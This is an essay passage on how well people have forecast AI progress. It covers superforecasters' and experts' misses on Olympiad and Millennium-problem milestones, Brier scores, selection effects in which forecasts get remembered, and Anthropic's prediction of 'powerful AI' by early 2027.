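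Forecasters with excellent records also did badly on AI. "Superforecasters" scored in roughly the top 2% in large tournaments, mostly on questions about world politics. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI did reach gold by then, so those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50.

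A Brier score, where lower is better, can still mislead when questions differ in difficulty. In 2024 Aidan McLaughlin, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He missed by about eight months and scores 0.36. The median expert, who also gave 60% but with a deadline of 2040, scores 0.16 despite expecting the event far later than it happened. A fairer test would ask everyone for a probability for each year.

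Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked when an AI working independently would solve such a problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters settled on December 2035. Under those terms, the question may stay open for some time, since people chose the problems and often suggested a strategy. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that researchers still do this, but says AI has clearly crossed a threshold.

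Forecasters have started to adjust their predictions. In a spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. When the survey opened, the best AI could manage tasks of 1.5 hours. Before it closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

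### Who was too early, and who too late

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve forecasts about 2025 that people had volunteered, mostly online. Ten were wrong or mostly wrong, and nine of those ten overestimated AI. But in the surveys, where organisers chose the questions and every participant answered them, most participants underestimated it.

Taylor attributes much of the difference to a selection effect. People who expect nothing remarkable next year have little reason to announce it, and conference organizers have little reason to invite them to speak. The public can therefore conclude that AI forecasts are always inflated even while the average expert is too cautious.

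Having money at stake pushes speakers towards early dates, but these speakers often have better information. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to 18. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if one counts only code at Anthropic.

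The rule would have failed badly for Musk's million robotaxis, which are more than six years late. It also comes from a short and unusually fast period. Todd himself argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he says his own forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders know what their unreleased models can do months before the public or superforecasters do. That advantage should shrink for more distant dates, because the leaders are guessing about those too.

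Forecasts about what AI can do have tended to hold up better than forecasts about how people will use it. AI in radiology, virtual reality and robotaxis all required people to buy equipment, change rules or trust a machine with someone's life. Using AI in mathematics required almost none of this, because a computer can check a proof and institutions don't have to reorganise.

But deployment has not always been slow. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey that asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Even this enthusiastic group, half of whom expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, underestimated sales. Programmers and office workers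 could start using a chatbot right away, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator. A common mistake in forecasting both benchmarks and revenue was to assume that growth would slow.

### Which forecasts people remember

If 64 commentators each answered six yes-or-no questions about the future by tossing a coin, on average one of them would get all six right. If conferences then invited back only that person, audiences would see a perfect record and not the records of the other 63. Kurzweil's admirers recall his prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997, more often than his 105 statements about 2019.

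Sceptics also benefit when people forget past claims. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even cautious computer scientists would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people now deny having set such tests and pick new ones. Optimists can change their criteria too, as OpenAI did when it loosened its definition of an automated research intern before the deadline.

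When organisers fix a list of questions in advance, everyone answers the same ones and the misses stay on the record, which makes it harder to count only the successes. Results from such lists also show that a good record in one area proves little about another. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who were accurate about the next few years did not hold consistently different views about the risk of human extinction from those who were inaccurate.

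One large forecast will soon be tested. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, by which it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks and can control physical equipment. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly refute the forecast by the middle of 2027. The autumn's proofs show that AI can already meet the standard in mathematics, but the forecast covered most disciplines, and few of them have a program that can check the answers.
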